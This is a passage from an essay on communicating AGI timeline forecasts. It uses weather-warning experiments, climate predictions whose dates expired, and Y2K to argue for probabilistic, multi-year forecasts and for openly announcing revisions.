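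Experiments can show more clearly what causes a loss of trust. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that more false alarms led to a moderate cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both findings can hold if only a large change in the ratio has much effect.

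*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) describes another experiment, in which 398 students advised schools on whether to close because of snow. For each of 130 decisions, the students saw two forecasts of Wednesday's snow, one issued on Monday and one on Tuesday, and rated how much they trusted each. Half of them also saw the probability of six inches or more, the amount at which schools were supposed to close.

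Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust, but less so when the students had also seen a probability. Those students made better decisions too. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a forecast seems "less wrong" if it included the possibility of no snow from the start. It may also seem more honest, because people already know that weather forecasts are uncertain.

Under the scoring rules, a good adviser would raise many false alarms. Students lost two points for advising a school to close and six for leaving it open in heavy snow, so closing was worthwhile whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. A student who closed a school every time the chance was 40% would be wrong three times out of five, but would lose fewer points on average than one who kept it open. The larger the possible loss compared with the harm done by a precaution, the more false alarms it makes sense to accept.

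This supports Chappell's view that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions, but only if someone can estimate the chance. The students could learn from experience how often a 40% forecast came true. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, heavy snow came half the time regardless of the forecast probability, and adding probabilities did not help. Nobody can yet check whether events that AGI forecasters give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

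The students also had no reason to suspect the forecasters' motives. Burgeno and Joslyn distinguished trust based on past performance from trust in someone's intentions, and measured only the first. Critics who treat AGI forecasts as marketing doubt the forecasters' intentions, so a carefully stated probability may not reassure them.

### Expired climate dates and Y2K

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are closer to AI warnings because they also concern unprecedented disasters. In *Apocalypse now*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed a set of these forecasts and observed that people see apocalyptic predictions only when they fail. They found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, so the public may mostly encounter the forecasts that sound most certain, which damage trust the most when they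 fail.

Rode and Fischbeck also argue that when climate scientists try to appear unanimous, they may make the danger seem more serious but damage their credibility. The study's figures measure how visible the forecasts were rather than how many people believed them, so they don't show that expired dates reduced trust. Climate scientists can point to measured warming, which continues whether or not a particular prediction of disaster comes true. People who warn about superintelligence can point to improving AI systems, but that improvement is weaker evidence of danger than measured warming is.

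The millennium bug, or Y2K, shows why it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a warning that worked. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent years fixing the programs. When only minor problems occurred on 1 January 2000, some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought the danger had been exaggerated.

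Comparing places that prepared with places that didn't can help settle such a dispute. Some countries that did much less work also avoided serious trouble, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But many of them relied less on computers or used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. If humanity takes precautions and survives superintelligence, there will be no unprepared group to compare it with.

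People knew when the Y2K problem would occur but disagreed about how much damage it would do, whereas AGI forecasters are uncertain about both the timing and the damage. Prevention is also a poor explanation for why AGI didn't arrive by the dates that have already passed, since companies were trying to build it as fast as they could. It would be a better explanation for later missed dates if governments or companies slowed development because of the warnings.

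### How to give a date

This evidence suggests that forecasters should say "I think there is a 10% chance by the end of 2028" instead of "it could happen by 2028", and should define "it". Listeners can then work out how much a miss should count. The experiments with weather forecasts suggest that ordinary people can use such numbers. Forecasters should also make predictions about the next year or two, so that people can see how often their 10% and 70% forecasts come true.

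They should also avoid naming a single year. A forecast such as "10% by 2028, 50% by 2037 and 80% by 2060" is less memorable, but nobody can reasonably call it wrong on 1 January 2029. *AI 2027* has a single year in its title, which will need repeated explanation if that year passes uneventfully.

It is less clear whether forecasters should publish every change of mind. Meteorologists sometimes avoid revising a forecast because they fear losing people's trust. Two earlier studies from Joslyn's laboratory found that revisions reduced trust, though one of them compared revisions with errors and found that errors reduced it more. But in the 2023 experiment, the students trusted revised forecasts more, perhaps because the change reminded them that the weather was uncertain.

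Keeping quiet about a change of mind is probably worse than announcing it, because the forecaster then has to defend a date he no longer believes. Kokotajlo pushed back his 2028 median well before that year arrived, which makes the change harder to dismiss as an excuse. But revisions to AGI dates deserve less confidence than revisions to snow forecasts. Snow forecasts usually improve as the storm gets closer, but nobody knows whether AGI is close enough for the latest forecast to be more accurate.

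When a date passes, the forecaster should explain what went wrong. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness from agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism and increase trust. An explanation might also persuade some people that the forecaster had a good reason for the warning, and many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed seemed to care about that.

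The obvious objection to cautious warnings is that people ignore them. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade reached an enormous audience, and a spread of probabilities over forty years probably wouldn't have. Rode and Fischbeck's findings suggest that uncertainty makes a forecast less visible. Politicians can also easily leave a danger with no date to their successors.

However, getting people's attention does not necessarily win their support. Menon and Zhang's participants all read the forecasts they were given, but the earlier dates did not change which policies they wanted. A forecaster who exaggerates how soon AGI will arrive may therefore gain publicity now and lose trust later without changing what anyone does.

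Forecasters can use Russell's subtraction to give politicians a deadline without claiming to know when AGI will arrive. If there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2032, and a system for inspecting AI laboratories would take four years to build, a government that wants to be ready by then has to start by 2028. If 2032 passes without superintelligence, the government will have built the system earlier than it needed to, but the 10% forecast won't have been wrong.
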